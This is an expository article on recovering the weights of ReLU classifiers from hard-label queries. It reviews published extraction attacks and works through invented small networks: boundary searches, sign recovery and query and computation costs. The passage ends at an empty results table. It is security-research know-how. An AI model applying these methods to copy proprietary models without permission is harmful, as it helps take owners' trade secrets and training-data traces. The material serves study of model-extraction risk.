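# Extracting neural networks with several outputs when only the predicted label is visible

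## Networks, labels and the aim of extraction

A model extraction attack is an attempt to recover the internals of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. In a neural network, the internals are the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1990s. Cryptographers have recently taken it up too, because a neural network resembles a block cipher. Both alternate linear steps that contain secret numbers with nonlinear steps that are public. In the hardest version of the problem, the attacker sees only the predicted label, such as "dog" or "car". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such attack on deep networks, but it worked only for networks with one output, which can separate only two classes. Most classifiers have more classes,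 and it is not obvious how much of the attack carries over to them.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that owners treat trained weights as trade secrets because the data, the tuning and the final training run are all expensive. Attackers may want to use the model without paying for it, or they may want a private copy they can search for inputs that fool the original or for traces of the people whose data was used to train it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this second aim reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

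### The network

A fully connected ReLU network passes a list of real numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before, adds a number called its bias, and applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden layer therefore turns a vector z into max(Wz + b, 0), where each row of W holds the weights of one neuron and b holds the biases. The output layer computes Wz + b without a ReLU, and the resulting numbers are called logits. A classifier with m classes has m logits, one for each class, while a single-output network returns one number that separates two classes.

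Papers describe a network's shape by listing the widths of its layers. For example, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Eurocrypt 2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues attacked a 3072-256-256-256-64-10 network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. Only 650 of its 935,370 weights and biases are in the output layer (64 × 10 weights and 10 biases), so nearly all the values an attacker wants are in the hidden layers.

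A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. On either side of that switch ReLU is a straight line. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is therefore a chain of affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and such a chain is itself affine:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Fδ

The matrix F is the product of the layers' weight matrices after setting the rows of inactive neurons to zero. A ReLU cell is a region of input space in which no neuron switches between active and inactive.

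An invented network of shape 2-2-3 makes this concrete. Its hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Its logits are f₁ = 2h₁ − h₂, f₂ = h₁ + h₂ − 1 and f₃ = 2 − h₁. Two neurons that can each be on or off give four cells here:

| Active neurons | Cell | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ > 2, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 | x₁ + x₂ − 3 | 4 − x₁ − x₂ |
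| second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, x₁ > x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | x₁ − x₂ − 1 | 2 |
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 2, x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 | 2x₁ − 3 | 4 − x₁ − x₂ |

At the input (3, 1) both neurons are active with value 2, and the logits are 2, 3 and 0. At (1, 3) only the first is active, and the logits are 4, 1 and 0. The neurons switch between active and inactive on the lines x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ = x₂, which are their critical hyperplanes. In a deeper network, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives piecewise affine inputs, so its critical hyperplane is flat inside each cell of the first layer and can bend at the cell's edges.

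### From logits to a label

The hard label is the only output the user sees when the service hides the logits. For a single-output network, Chen and colleagues define it as 1 if f(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. For several outputs, it is the index of the largest logit, or the lower index if two logits tie for largest. The invented network thus returns label 2 at (3, 1) and label 1 at (1, 3). *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) describes the case of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the network computes ten logits and the user sees one digit.

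Many classifiers turn their logits into probabilities before they pick a label, usually with softmax, which gives class j the probability exp(fⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(fₖ) over all classes. An attacker who sees only labels can ignore this step because it doesn't change the label. The exponential function is strictly increasing and all classes share the same denominator, so the largest logit always becomes the largest probability. In an example from the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and the second class is largest in both cases. The attacker can also ignore the sigmoid function, which is used for a single output, because it is strictly increasing and sends zero to one half, so the probability is above one half exactly when f(x) is above zero.

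The invented network shows one way that labels carry information about hidden neurons. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Classes 1 and 3 meet where f₁ = f₃, which is the line x₁ + x₂ = 8/3 when the second neuron is off and the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 when it is on. The two lines join at (4/3, 4/3), which lies on x₁ = x₂, the critical hyperplane of the second neuron. Someone who traced the boundary using only labels would notice the bend there and so find a point at which a hidden neuron switches.

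### What the attacker sees and may do

Jagielski and colleagues sort the feedback from a query into five kinds, from least to most:

- **Label:** the most likely class and nothing else.
- **Label and score:** that class with its probability.
- **Top-k scores:** the k most likely classes with their probabilities.
- **Scores:** the probabilities of all classes.
- **Logits:** the raw output.

A label carries far less information than a full set of logits. Ten logits at 64-bit precision can carry up to 640 bits, while a label carries at most one bit with two classes and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits with ten. A query reaches the ten-class maximum only if the attacker beforehand thinks all ten labels equally likely, which is seldom the case. For example, an attacker who searches for the boundary between a "cat" input and a "dog" input by repeated halving mostly gets one of those two labels back, and a choice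 between two labels carries at most one bit.

The ceiling implies a minimum number of queries for the ten-class network above, which can be estimated with a rough count that is not from the literature. The network's 935,370 parameters, at 64 bits each, come to about 60 million bits. Recovering arbitrary parameters at full precision would take at least 60 million queries at one bit each, or 18 million at 3.32 bits. Having ten classes instead of two lowers this minimum by a factor of at most 3.32, so any larger effect of the extra classes on an attack must come from something other than the number of bits in each answer.

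The rest of the set-up comes largely from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, and later papers have kept most of it:

- The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the width of each.
- The attacker may submit any real numbers as input.
- The network computes with high precision, typically 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.
- All activation functions are ReLUs, and the layers are fully connected.

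The 2020 list also included access to the raw output, which Chen and colleagues dropped, and to a single output number, which they kept.

The assumption that the attacker can submit any real-valued input is probably the least realistic. Pixel values in an ordinary image come in 256 steps, and a search that keeps halving the distance to the boundary soon needs far finer ones. The precision of the attacker's arithmetic is less of an obstacle in principle. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues note that multiplying the number of bits by k shrinks rounding errors exponentially and makes the arithmetic only about k² times slower.

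The attacker also chooses queries adaptively, picking each input after seeing the earlier answers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) recalls a 1993 result of Blum and Rivest for a fixed, adversarially chosen collection of inputs and outputs. Deciding whether some network with two layers and three neurons fits such a collection is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. Adaptivity matters a lot because an attacker who picks the inputs is unlikely to encounter that worst case.

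### What counts as success

An attacker could train a new network on the original's outputs instead of recovering its weights. Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely such a copy can match the original, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the copies the same random starting weights as the original and the same random order of training data, so the only randomness left was in the graphics processor's arithmetic. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test pictures and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs.

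Cryptanalytic attacks have the stricter goal of functional equivalence, which means that the extracted network gives the same output as the original on every input. When only labels are visible, the corresponding goal is the same label on every input. This is hard to check for large networks, since Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights. Experiments therefore often report label agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two networks give the same label. This measure can be misleading, as the Fashion-MNIST figures show, because the same pair of networks can score very differently on pictures and on noise.

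The original weights themselves are out of reach whatever the feedback. Two changes to a network leave its output untouched at every input:

- **Reordering.** Swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes the same function.
- **Scaling.** Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant c, and divide its outgoing weights by c. In the invented network, h₁ could become max(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4, 0), with outgoing weights 1, 1/2 and −1/2 in place of 2, 1 and −1. All three logits stay as they were.

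Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is a region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights up to these two symmetries. It follows that the number of independent directions in which the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because scaling removes one direction per neuron. For the 2-2-3 shape, that is 15 − 2 = 13. But for some architectures, they also construct regions where the weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no smaller network of the same depth can compute it. The theorem also assumes that the logits are known at every input. Labels give less information and leave some additional freedom in the output layer.

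Since an attacker cannot detect positive scaling, they only need to recover each hidden neuron's weights up to a positive factor. Label-only attacks usually do this in two stages. The first finds the neuron's signature, which is its weight vector up to an unknown non-zero factor. For example, the first neuron of the invented network has weights (1, 1), so (−3, −3) is also a valid signature. The signature and the bias, scaled by the same factor, determine the critical hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 2, but not the side of that line on which the neuron is active. The second stage finds the sign, which determines that side.

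Adjusting a neuron's outgoing weights can correct a wrong scale but not a wrong sign. A wrong sign would turn h₁ into max(2 − x₁ − x₂, 0), which is 0 at (3, 1), where the true neuron gives 2. This problem is specific to functions like ReLU. In a tanh network, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together changes nothing, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

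Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, remove the scale from the start by giving each hidden neuron's weight vector length one. Once the signature is known, only two candidates remain for each neuron, and the sign is the single bit that distinguishes them. The attacker needs the signs of all the neurons in a layer to compute the layer's output and start on the next layer. Guessing them blindly in a layer of 256 neurons would mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

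## Several outputs in attacks that see scores, and in linear models

The exact label-only extraction method for linear models fails when there are more than two classes, even though these models have no hidden neurons. This problem arose long before anyone extracted a deep network from labels alone. Attacks that read the logits don't have this problem, and one of their steps works better with ten outputs than with one.

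### Linear models

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who wants to know which messages a filter will let through. The filter is a linear classifier with two labels: it flags a message x if w·x exceeds a threshold. The spammer sees only the label, and starts with one flagged message and one that passes. The weights then come out in three steps:

1. Change the features of the flagged message, one at a time, to those of the passing one until the label flips. The last feature changed has a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign.
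2. Set the size of that weight to 1, since scaling the weights and the threshold together changes no label. Search along this feature for a point very close to the boundary, then step one unit away from it.
3. From there, search along every other feature for the distance t at which the label flips. That feature's weight has size 1/t.

Lowd and Meek prove that this finds each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε with a polynomial number of queries, given a lower bound on the ratio between any two non-zero weights.

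Eleven years later, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared this attack with ones that read probabilities. They also attacked multi-class logistic regression, which computes one logit wᵢ·x + βᵢ per class and usually applies softmax. With c classes and d features, the model has c(d + 1) parameters. Each reply contains c probabilities and so gives the attacker c equations, which they solved numerically. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, and 530 queries gave full agreement.

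Softmax probabilities in fact allow a shortcut that the paper does not use. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is a logit difference, which is linear in the unknowns:

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (βᵢ − βⱼ)

In exact arithmetic, d + 1 well-chosen queries therefore determine every logit difference, however many classes there are. The ten-class digit model in the paper has 64 features, so it would take 65 queries instead of the 650 that Tramèr and colleagues used.

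With labels alone, the picture changes:

| Attack on logistic regression | Attacker sees | Classes | Average queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving equations | probabilities | two | 41 | full agreement on tested inputs |
| Solving equations | probabilities | three or more | 260 | full agreement on tested inputs |
| Lowd–Meek | label | two | about 2,050 | weights recovered by line search |
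| Adaptive retraining | label | two | 827 | over 99% agreement |
| Retraining | label | three or more | 26,000 | over 99.9% agreement |

Only the retraining attacks, which train a fresh model on labelled queries instead of solving for the weights, covered more than two classes with labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the queries: uniformly at random, by line searches towards the boundary, and adaptively, near the boundary of the copy trained so far. The adaptive method did best on multi-class models. Line searches did no better than random points, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker has to split the searches across several boundaries. On multi-class neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, neither line searches nor adaptive queries helped much. With an average of 108,200 labels per network, the copies agreed with the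 originals on 99.16% of test data and 98.24% of uniform inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues state that the Lowd–Meek attack does not apply to more than two classes, even when every piece of the boundary is flat. It fails, for example, on an invented linear model whose logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are x₁ + x₂, 0 and 3x₂ − 1. Classes 1 and 2 meet on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the two features have equal weight there. The attacker starts at (0, 0), steps one unit to (−1, 0), which has label 2, and then increases x₂ until the label changes at x₂ = t. The attacker then estimates the weight of x₂ relative to x₁ as 1/t. With only the first two classes, t would be 1 and the estimate would be correct, but here the label changes to class 3 at x₂ = 1/3, so the estimate is 3.

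The attacker can notice the mistake because the new label is 3, not 1. A first step of 0.1 instead of 1 would have avoided it, since the label changes to 1 at x₂ = 0.1, well before class 3 becomes the predicted label. So the procedure fails as written, but this example doesn't show that the labels lack the information.

### Finding hidden neurons from slopes

Attacks on deep networks with visible outputs rely mainly on the output's slope. Carlini and colleagues pick a random line through input space and follow the output along it. The slope stays constant until some neuron switches, so if the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the interval contains a critical point, an input at which a neuron switches. The attacker halves the interval and repeats the test until they locate the point.

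The 2-2-3 network from the previous section is an example. As x₁ moves from 1 to 3 with x₂ fixed at 2, the first neuron stays active and the second switches on at x₁ = 2. At that point, the slopes of the three logits with respect to x₁ change from 2, 1 and −1 to 1, 2 and −1. The first two logits have a kink there, but the third does not because the second neuron's outgoing weight to it is zero.

The same jump gives the neuron's signature. The attacker measures how much the slope changes across the critical point in each input direction. All contributions from other neurons cancel, leaving the target neuron's incoming weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the later layers. In the example, the first logit's slope changes by −1 in the x₁ direction and by +1 in the x₂ direction. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown factor and leaves −1, the correct ratio for weights (1, −1).

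From the second layer on, the attacker has less control over the neurons' inputs. Inactive neurons in the previous layer output zero, so one critical point usually reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the attacker has to merge several partial signatures.

All of this needs only one logit, so the 2020 paper treats the number of outputs as a detail. Its assumptions include "Without loss of generality we require the output dimensionality is 1", and a footnote calls the use of ReLU the only fundamental assumption. The networks in its main results all have one output, and the largest is a 784-128-1 network with about 100,000 parameters.

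The paper does not justify "without loss of generality", but doing so is easy. An attacker who receives ten logits can recover the hidden layers from one of them and ignore the other nine. The output layer is then an affine function of known quantities. If the last hidden layer has width n, then n + 1 suitable queries determine all ten rows of output weights at once, because each reply contains all ten logits. The argument fails only if the chosen logit does not depend on some neuron, as with the third logit above, in which case the attacker can switch to another logit.

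### Ten logits and the sign of a neuron

Canales-Martínez and colleagues dropped the single-output assumption and used the extra logits. Their best-known test was on a 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 network, which sorts colour photographs into ten classes and has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters.

Their main method for finding signs, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point x of the target neuron. The attacker computes a tiny input change Δ that moves the target neuron's sum as much as possible relative to the sums of its neighbours. Either x + Δ or x − Δ activates the neuron, and on that side the change in the neuron's sum reaches the output. On the other side, ReLU blocks it. The attacker compares the two output changes and takes the side with the larger one to be the active side.

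Other active neurons in the layer add noise, which appears on both sides with opposite signs. If the target contributes t to a logit and the others contribute n, the logit changes by t + n on the active side and by −n on the inactive side. A single logit gives the wrong answer when t and n have opposite signs and |t| is less than 2|n|. With several logits, the attacker compares the Euclidean lengths of the two vectors of changes. The numbers below are invented:

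| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target neuron, t | −4 | 3 | −2 | |
| Other neurons, n | 3 | 1 | −1 | |
| Active side, t + n | −1 | 4 | −3 | 5.1 |
| Inactive side, −n | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3.3 |

Logit 1 alone would point to the wrong side, but the three together point to the right one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say several outputs help because all the logits are less likely to point the wrong way at the same critical point than a single logit is. They also repeat the test at 200 critical points per neuron and take the majority result. On the ten-class network, this gave every sign correctly in hidden layers three to six and all but three of 256 in layer seven. The three errors were among the decisions the method had marked as uncertain.

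Extra outputs help only the wiggle. A second method, for layers where the attacker has enough control over the inputs, solves a system of linear equations using one output, and the paper remarks that extra outputs "can be simply ignored". A third, for the last hidden layer, needed 256 equations for the neurons and ten more for the output biases. Softmax probabilities would work in place of logits, since they still show the abrupt change at a critical point. The paper lists extraction from class decisions alone as an open problem.

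The experiment recovered only the signs of a ten-output network and took the signatures as known, so it was not a full extraction. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the 2020 signature method with the wiggle and found that recovering signatures now takes nearly all the time. In their larger models, signs accounted for as little as 0.002% of it. The ten-output test therefore covered the part of extraction that takes little time. Foerster and colleagues ran complete extractions on single-output networks, including a 16,721-parameter MNIST network with two hidden layers, which took 98 minutes. Even their MNIST network with eight hidden layers has only one output, although there are ten digits.

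### Where score-based attacks stood in 2026

Depth and rounding errors, not the number of outputs, have limited recent work on these attacks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025; presented at Eurocrypt 2026) reports that earlier signature extraction had reached three layers at most. It attributes the failures to equations for a deep neuron's weights that can have too few independent rows, and to critical points from later layers that get mistaken for ones in the layer under attack. To supply the missing rows, the paper combines equations from several critical points of the same neuron. It demonstrates the improvements on the fourth layer of a 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, which again has a single output.

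Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, went back to the outputs that signature extraction had been throwing away. They collect the slopes of all logits in a matrix with one row per logit and one column per input. When a single neuron switches, the matrix changes by the product of a column and a row. At the kink in the 2-2-3 network, for example, the change is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
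|---|---|---|
| Logit 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Logit 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Logit 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every non-zero row is a multiple of (1, −1), the neuron's incoming weights, and every column is a multiple of (−1, 1, 0), its outgoing weights. Each logit with a non-zero row therefore provides another measurement of the same signature, and the attacker can combine these measurements to reduce rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, the extra rows would add no information about the signature.

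Abad and colleagues tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, pooling reduced the error in a signature's direction by a factor of about 13 for random weights and 18 for trained ones, compared with reading one row of the same matrix. Both methods used 1,570 queries per neuron. In 64-bit arithmetic, one row already gave the direction almost perfectly. In 16-bit arithmetic, pooling made the results slightly worse for trained networks, and very few attempted crossings were usable. Abad and colleagues improved one step and did not carry out a full extraction, so the gain for deep networks is unmeasured.

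### Why a class is different from a logit

When the attacker can see the logits, measuring their slopes at one input takes d + 1 queries for d input dimensions, however many logits there are. With 3,072 input dimensions, 3,073 queries give 3,072 slopes for a single-output network and 30,720 for a ten-class one.

Under hard labels, an added class only adds another logit that could be the largest, and the attacker gets no extra number to measure. On the segment used above, with x₂ = 2 and x₁ between 1 and 3, the second neuron switches halfway along, but the label is 1 throughout, so the label-only attacker sees no change.

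An attacker who sees only labels has to look at the decision boundary instead, and an extra class can move it. In the 2-2-3 network, the boundary between classes 1 and 3 bends at (4/3, 4/3), where both logits equal 4/3. Suppose we add a fourth class whose logit is always 3/2. An attacker who sees logits measures an extra row of zero slopes, and the earlier measurements don't change. But class 4 now covers the old bend, which hides it from an attacker who sees only labels. The second neuron still bends the boundary, but at (11/8, 11/8), where classes 1 and 4 meet. The new boundary between classes 3 and 4 is straight where it crosses that neuron's critical hyperplane, so following it would not reveal the neuron.

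The 2020 assumption of a single output "without loss of generality" therefore does not carry over to attacks that see only the label. It depends on another assumption in the same list, that the attacker receives the complete output and can keep one logit and discard the rest. A label depends on all the logits, and the attacker cannot remove a class from the comparison, so the single output in Chen and colleagues' attack was a real restriction. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later worked with the boundary between any number of classes.

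## The first label-only attack and its single output

Four earlier papers on exact extraction from logits described hiding the logits as a defence. Chen and colleagues challenged that view at the Asiacrypt 2024 conference with an attack that recovers the weights and biases of a small single-output network from labels alone.

The attack starts from the decision boundary, where f(x) is zero, so an attacker who finds a boundary point knows the raw output there. A single boundary point gives no information about any particular hidden neuron, unlike the critical points used in attacks on logits, but the attacker can use a group of neighbouring boundary points to recover the affine function that the network computes in their ReLU cell. The attacker collects many of these local functions and works out which weights could have produced them.

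The extracted network f̂ counts as a success if

f̂(x) = c × f(x) for every input x,

where c is one fixed positive constant. No label can reveal c, because multiplying the output by a positive number never changes its sign. A negative c would swap the two labels everywhere.

The example used below is invented and small enough to solve by hand. It keeps the two hidden neurons of the earlier 2-2-3 network, h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and gives them a single output:

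f(x) = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3

This is also the difference between the second and third logits of the earlier network.

### Finding boundary points and local functions

The attacker starts at a random input and moves along a random direction, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. The attacker then repeatedly halves the segment containing the change until it is shorter than a chosen precision ε. In the example, the label is 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (5, 1). The successive midpoints have label 1 at x₁ = 2.5, label 0 at 1.25, label 0 at 1.875, and so on towards the boundary point (2, 1). Reaching a precision of 10⁻¹² takes about 42 halvings.

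Next, the attacker recovers the local function at that point. Both neurons are active at (2, 1), so the true function there is 3x₁ + x₂ − 7, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Raise x₁ by 0.1. The label becomes 1, so the coefficient of x₁ is positive.
2. From (2.1, 1), change x₂ until the label flips again. This happens at x₂ = 0.7, a change of −0.3.
3. Both ends of this detour lie on the boundary, so the two changes cancel: 0.1w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0. The ratio w₂/w₁ is therefore 1/3.
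4. Set w₁ to 1, which makes w₂ equal to 1/3, and choose the constant so that the function is zero at (2, 1). The result is x₁ + x₂/3 − 7/3.

This is the true function divided by 3. In general, the attacker recovers each local function divided by the size of its first non-zero coefficient. With d₀ inputs, the attacker pairs one coordinate with each of the others, so every boundary point requires up to d₀ − 1 further searches. The procedure resembles Lowd and Meek's attack on a linear spam filter, applied to one cell at a time.

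The detour has to stay inside the cell. If the attacker raised x₁ by 1 instead of 0.1, the search for x₂ would run along the line x₁ = 3, where f never falls below 1, so the label would stay at 1 and the search would fail.

The example has four cells, and the boundary passes through three of them. In the fourth, both neurons are off, so f is −3 and the label is always 0.

| Active neurons | A boundary point | True local function | Recovered function |
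|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 2.5) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 7 | x₁ + x₂ − 3.5 |
| second only | (2, −1) | x₁ − x₂ − 3 | x₁ − x₂ − 3 |
| both | (2, 1) | 3x₁ + x₂ − 7 | x₁ + x₂/3 − 7/3 |

The attacker sees only the last column and the points, and does not know which neurons are active at each one.

In a real attack, many boundary points fall in the same cell and produce the same function up to rounding, so the attacker keeps one copy. Sometimes a search crosses into a neighbouring cell and gets a coefficient wrong, but the others stay correct because the attacker finds each one separately. Chen and colleagues therefore treat two functions that differ in only a few coefficients as the same function, and keep the version that occurs far more often.

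### From local functions to weights

Let n be the number of hidden neurons. The attacker picks n + 1 of the recovered functions and assumes that they come from particular cells. For each hidden neuron, one function should come from a cell where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the other layers is active. The last function should come from a cell where all the hidden neurons are active.

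These cells are useful because they isolate one neuron at a time. Suppose that neuron j is the only active neuron in layer i. Everything after that layer then acts on a single number, so all the later layers together just multiply the neuron's output by some factor Gⱼ and add a constant. The coefficients of the local function are

Gⱼ × aⱼ × C

where aⱼ is the row of weights into neuron j and C is the product of the weight matrices of the earlier layers. The attacker works from the first layer onwards, so C is already known up to the scale of each neuron. Dividing by the size of the first coefficient removes the size of Gⱼ and leaves only its sign.

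If the attacker knows that sign, they can recover aⱼ by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per input coordinate and one unknown per neuron in the previous layer. The input must therefore have at least as many dimensions as that layer has neurons, which Chen and colleagues consider common in computer vision because images have many pixels. They also note that the method does not need all the conditions above, only that neuron j is alone in its own layer and the whole previous layer is active.

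The signs might seem to require one guess per neuron, but one guess per layer is enough. At the boundary point chosen for neuron j,

f(x) = Gⱼsⱼ + B = 0

where sⱼ is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, and B is the constant contributed by the later layers. The neuron is active, so sⱼ is positive, and Gⱼ and B must have opposite signs. The later layers are in the same state at all the points chosen for this layer, so B is the same number each time. Every Gⱼ in the layer therefore has the sign opposite to B's, and all of them are equal in sign. The attacker doesn't know the sign of B and has to try both possibilities, which makes k guesses for the whole network.

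In the example, B is −3 and the two factors are the output weights 2 and 1, both positive. With the correct guess, the functions x₁ + x₂ − 3.5 and x₁ − x₂ − 3 give the hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output weights u₁ and u₂ must then reproduce the coefficients (1, 1/3) from the cell in which both neurons are active:

u₁ + u₂ = 1 and u₁ − u₂ = 1/3

The solution is u₁ = 2/3 and u₂ = 1/3.

The biases come last, all at once. There are n + 1 of them, counting the output's, and the extracted network has to be zero at each of the n + 1 chosen points. In the example, this gives

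- (2/3)(3.5 + b₁) + b₃ = 0 at (1, 2.5)
- (1/3)(3 + b₂) + b₃ = 0 at (2, −1)
- (2/3)(3 + b₁) + (1/3)(1 + b₂) + b₃ = 0 at (2, 1)

and the solution is b₁ = −2, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = −1. The extracted network is (2/3)h₁ + (1/3)h₂ − 1, which is f/3. The constant c is 1/3 because x₁ has the coefficient 3 when both neurons are active.

If Gⱼ and B have the same sign, Gⱼsⱼ + B can't be zero, so the boundary never enters the cell that the attack needs. For instance, if the output in the example were 3h₁ − h₂ − 2 instead, it would reduce to −h₂ − 2 when only the second neuron is active. This is always negative, so that cell would contain no boundary point.

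For a network with one hidden layer, the condition is that all output weights share one sign and the output bias has the opposite sign. If these signs were independent coin flips, a network with four hidden neurons would meet the condition one time in sixteen. This estimate is not from the paper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the required pattern of active neurons "may not occur in some cases" and leave those cases to future work.

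### Discarding wrong candidates

Most choices of n + 1 functions assign at least one function to the wrong role. The attacker solves for a full set of weights and biases for each choice, which produces many candidate networks. The attacker then uses three checks to reduce the number of candidates.

The attacker computes the candidate network's local function for every possible combination of active neurons and compares the results with the functions collected from the original network. A 2048-4-1 network has at most 15 combinations to check, and a 32-2-2-1 network has at most 12. Chen and colleagues keep a candidate if it reproduces at least 95% of the functions that occurred more than once among the collected points. They don't require all of them because a few wrongly recovered functions usually remain after the earlier clean-up.

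The attacker computes the factors Gⱼ from the candidate's weights and compares their signs with those guessed at the start. This also rules out many candidates with functions in the wrong roles, since their signs are more or less random.

The attacker runs the surviving candidates on random inputs and keeps the one whose labels most often match the original network's. The experiments used a million inputs.

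The worked example has six candidates, because any of the three functions could belong to the cell with both neurons active, and the sign could be positive or negative. If the attacker assigns x₁ − x₂ − 3 to that cell and guesses a positive sign, the output weights come out as 3 and −2. They should have the same sign, so the attacker discards this candidate. Assigning x₁ + x₂ − 3.5 instead gives 3/2 and −1/2, which fails for the same reason. Both assignments also fail under a negative guess.

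This leaves the correct network and one with the right functions but the wrong sign guess:

−(2/3)max(2 − x₁ − x₂, 0) − (1/3)max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − 1

This network passes the sign check because both its output weights are negative, as guessed. It also passes the check on local functions, because each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have both changed sign, which leaves their products unchanged. Only the comparison of labels distinguishes it from the original network. Its output is never above −1, so it returns label 0 everywhere, while the original returns label 1 at (3, 1).

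### Queries and computation

Chen and colleagues estimate the two costs as roughly

- d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε) queries
- n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps of computation

The 2ⁿ in the query count comes from the search for suitable cells. Each of the n hidden neurons can be on or off, which allows up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the attacker cannot direct the search towards the n + 1 that the attack needs. The experiments therefore began with 8 × 2ⁿ random starting points and directions. Each boundary point needs about d₀ binary searches in total, and each search takes about log₂(1/ε) queries.

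The computation grows much faster. Up to 2ⁿ different local functions may turn up, and the attacker tries them in n + 1 roles, which gives about 2^(n² + n) choices. For each choice, the attacker tries 2ᵏ combinations of sign guesses and solves about n systems of linear equations per combination. With one hidden layer, that makes about 256 systems for two neurons, 8.4 million for four and 2⁷⁶ for eight. A blind search over all the parameters would still take far more work. The 32-2-2-1 network has 75 parameters of 64 bits each, so a blind search would take up to 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ trials, compared with about 2²⁴ steps for the attack.

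Later papers describe these query and time requirements differently. Carlini and colleagues write in 2025 that the 2024 attack needs a polynomial number of queries but exponential time, because it searches over all combinations of signs in a layer. They estimate that extracting their own ten-class network this way would take 2²⁵⁶ time. Ito and colleagues also write in 2026 that sign recovery is the part that takes exponential time.

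This doesn't match the 2024 paper, whose query formula is exponential in the number of neurons. The paper's experiments fit the formula well. For the 32-2-2-1 network, with 8 × 2⁴ starting points, 32 inputs and a precision of 10⁻¹⁴, the formula gives about 190,000 queries, and the attack used about 193,000. The count is polynomial only if the number of neurons stays fixed. Carlini and colleagues may have meant a narrower claim, since a footnote in their paper limits it to part of the parameters and to some architectures.

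Guessing the signs is also a small part of the computation. One guess per layer multiplies the work by 2ᵏ, which is 16 for the four hidden layers of the ten-class network. That network has 832 hidden neurons, so the 2024 formula would give about 2⁶⁹³⁰⁷⁰ steps, not 2²⁵⁶, and more than 2⁸³² queries. Nearly all the work comes from not knowing which neurons are active at a given boundary point.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2024 attack an "exponential-time extraction method" without singling out the signs. This description fits the original analysis better. The two papers have different first authors named Chen, but Xiaoyang Dong worked on both.

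### Experiments with two and four neurons

The computation limited Chen and colleagues to networks with at most four hidden neurons. They first attacked untrained networks with random weights. Each attack finished within several hours on a single processor core. The table gives some of the results:

| Network | Parameters | Search precision ε | Queries | Largest parameter error | Label agreement |
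|---|---|---|---|---|---|
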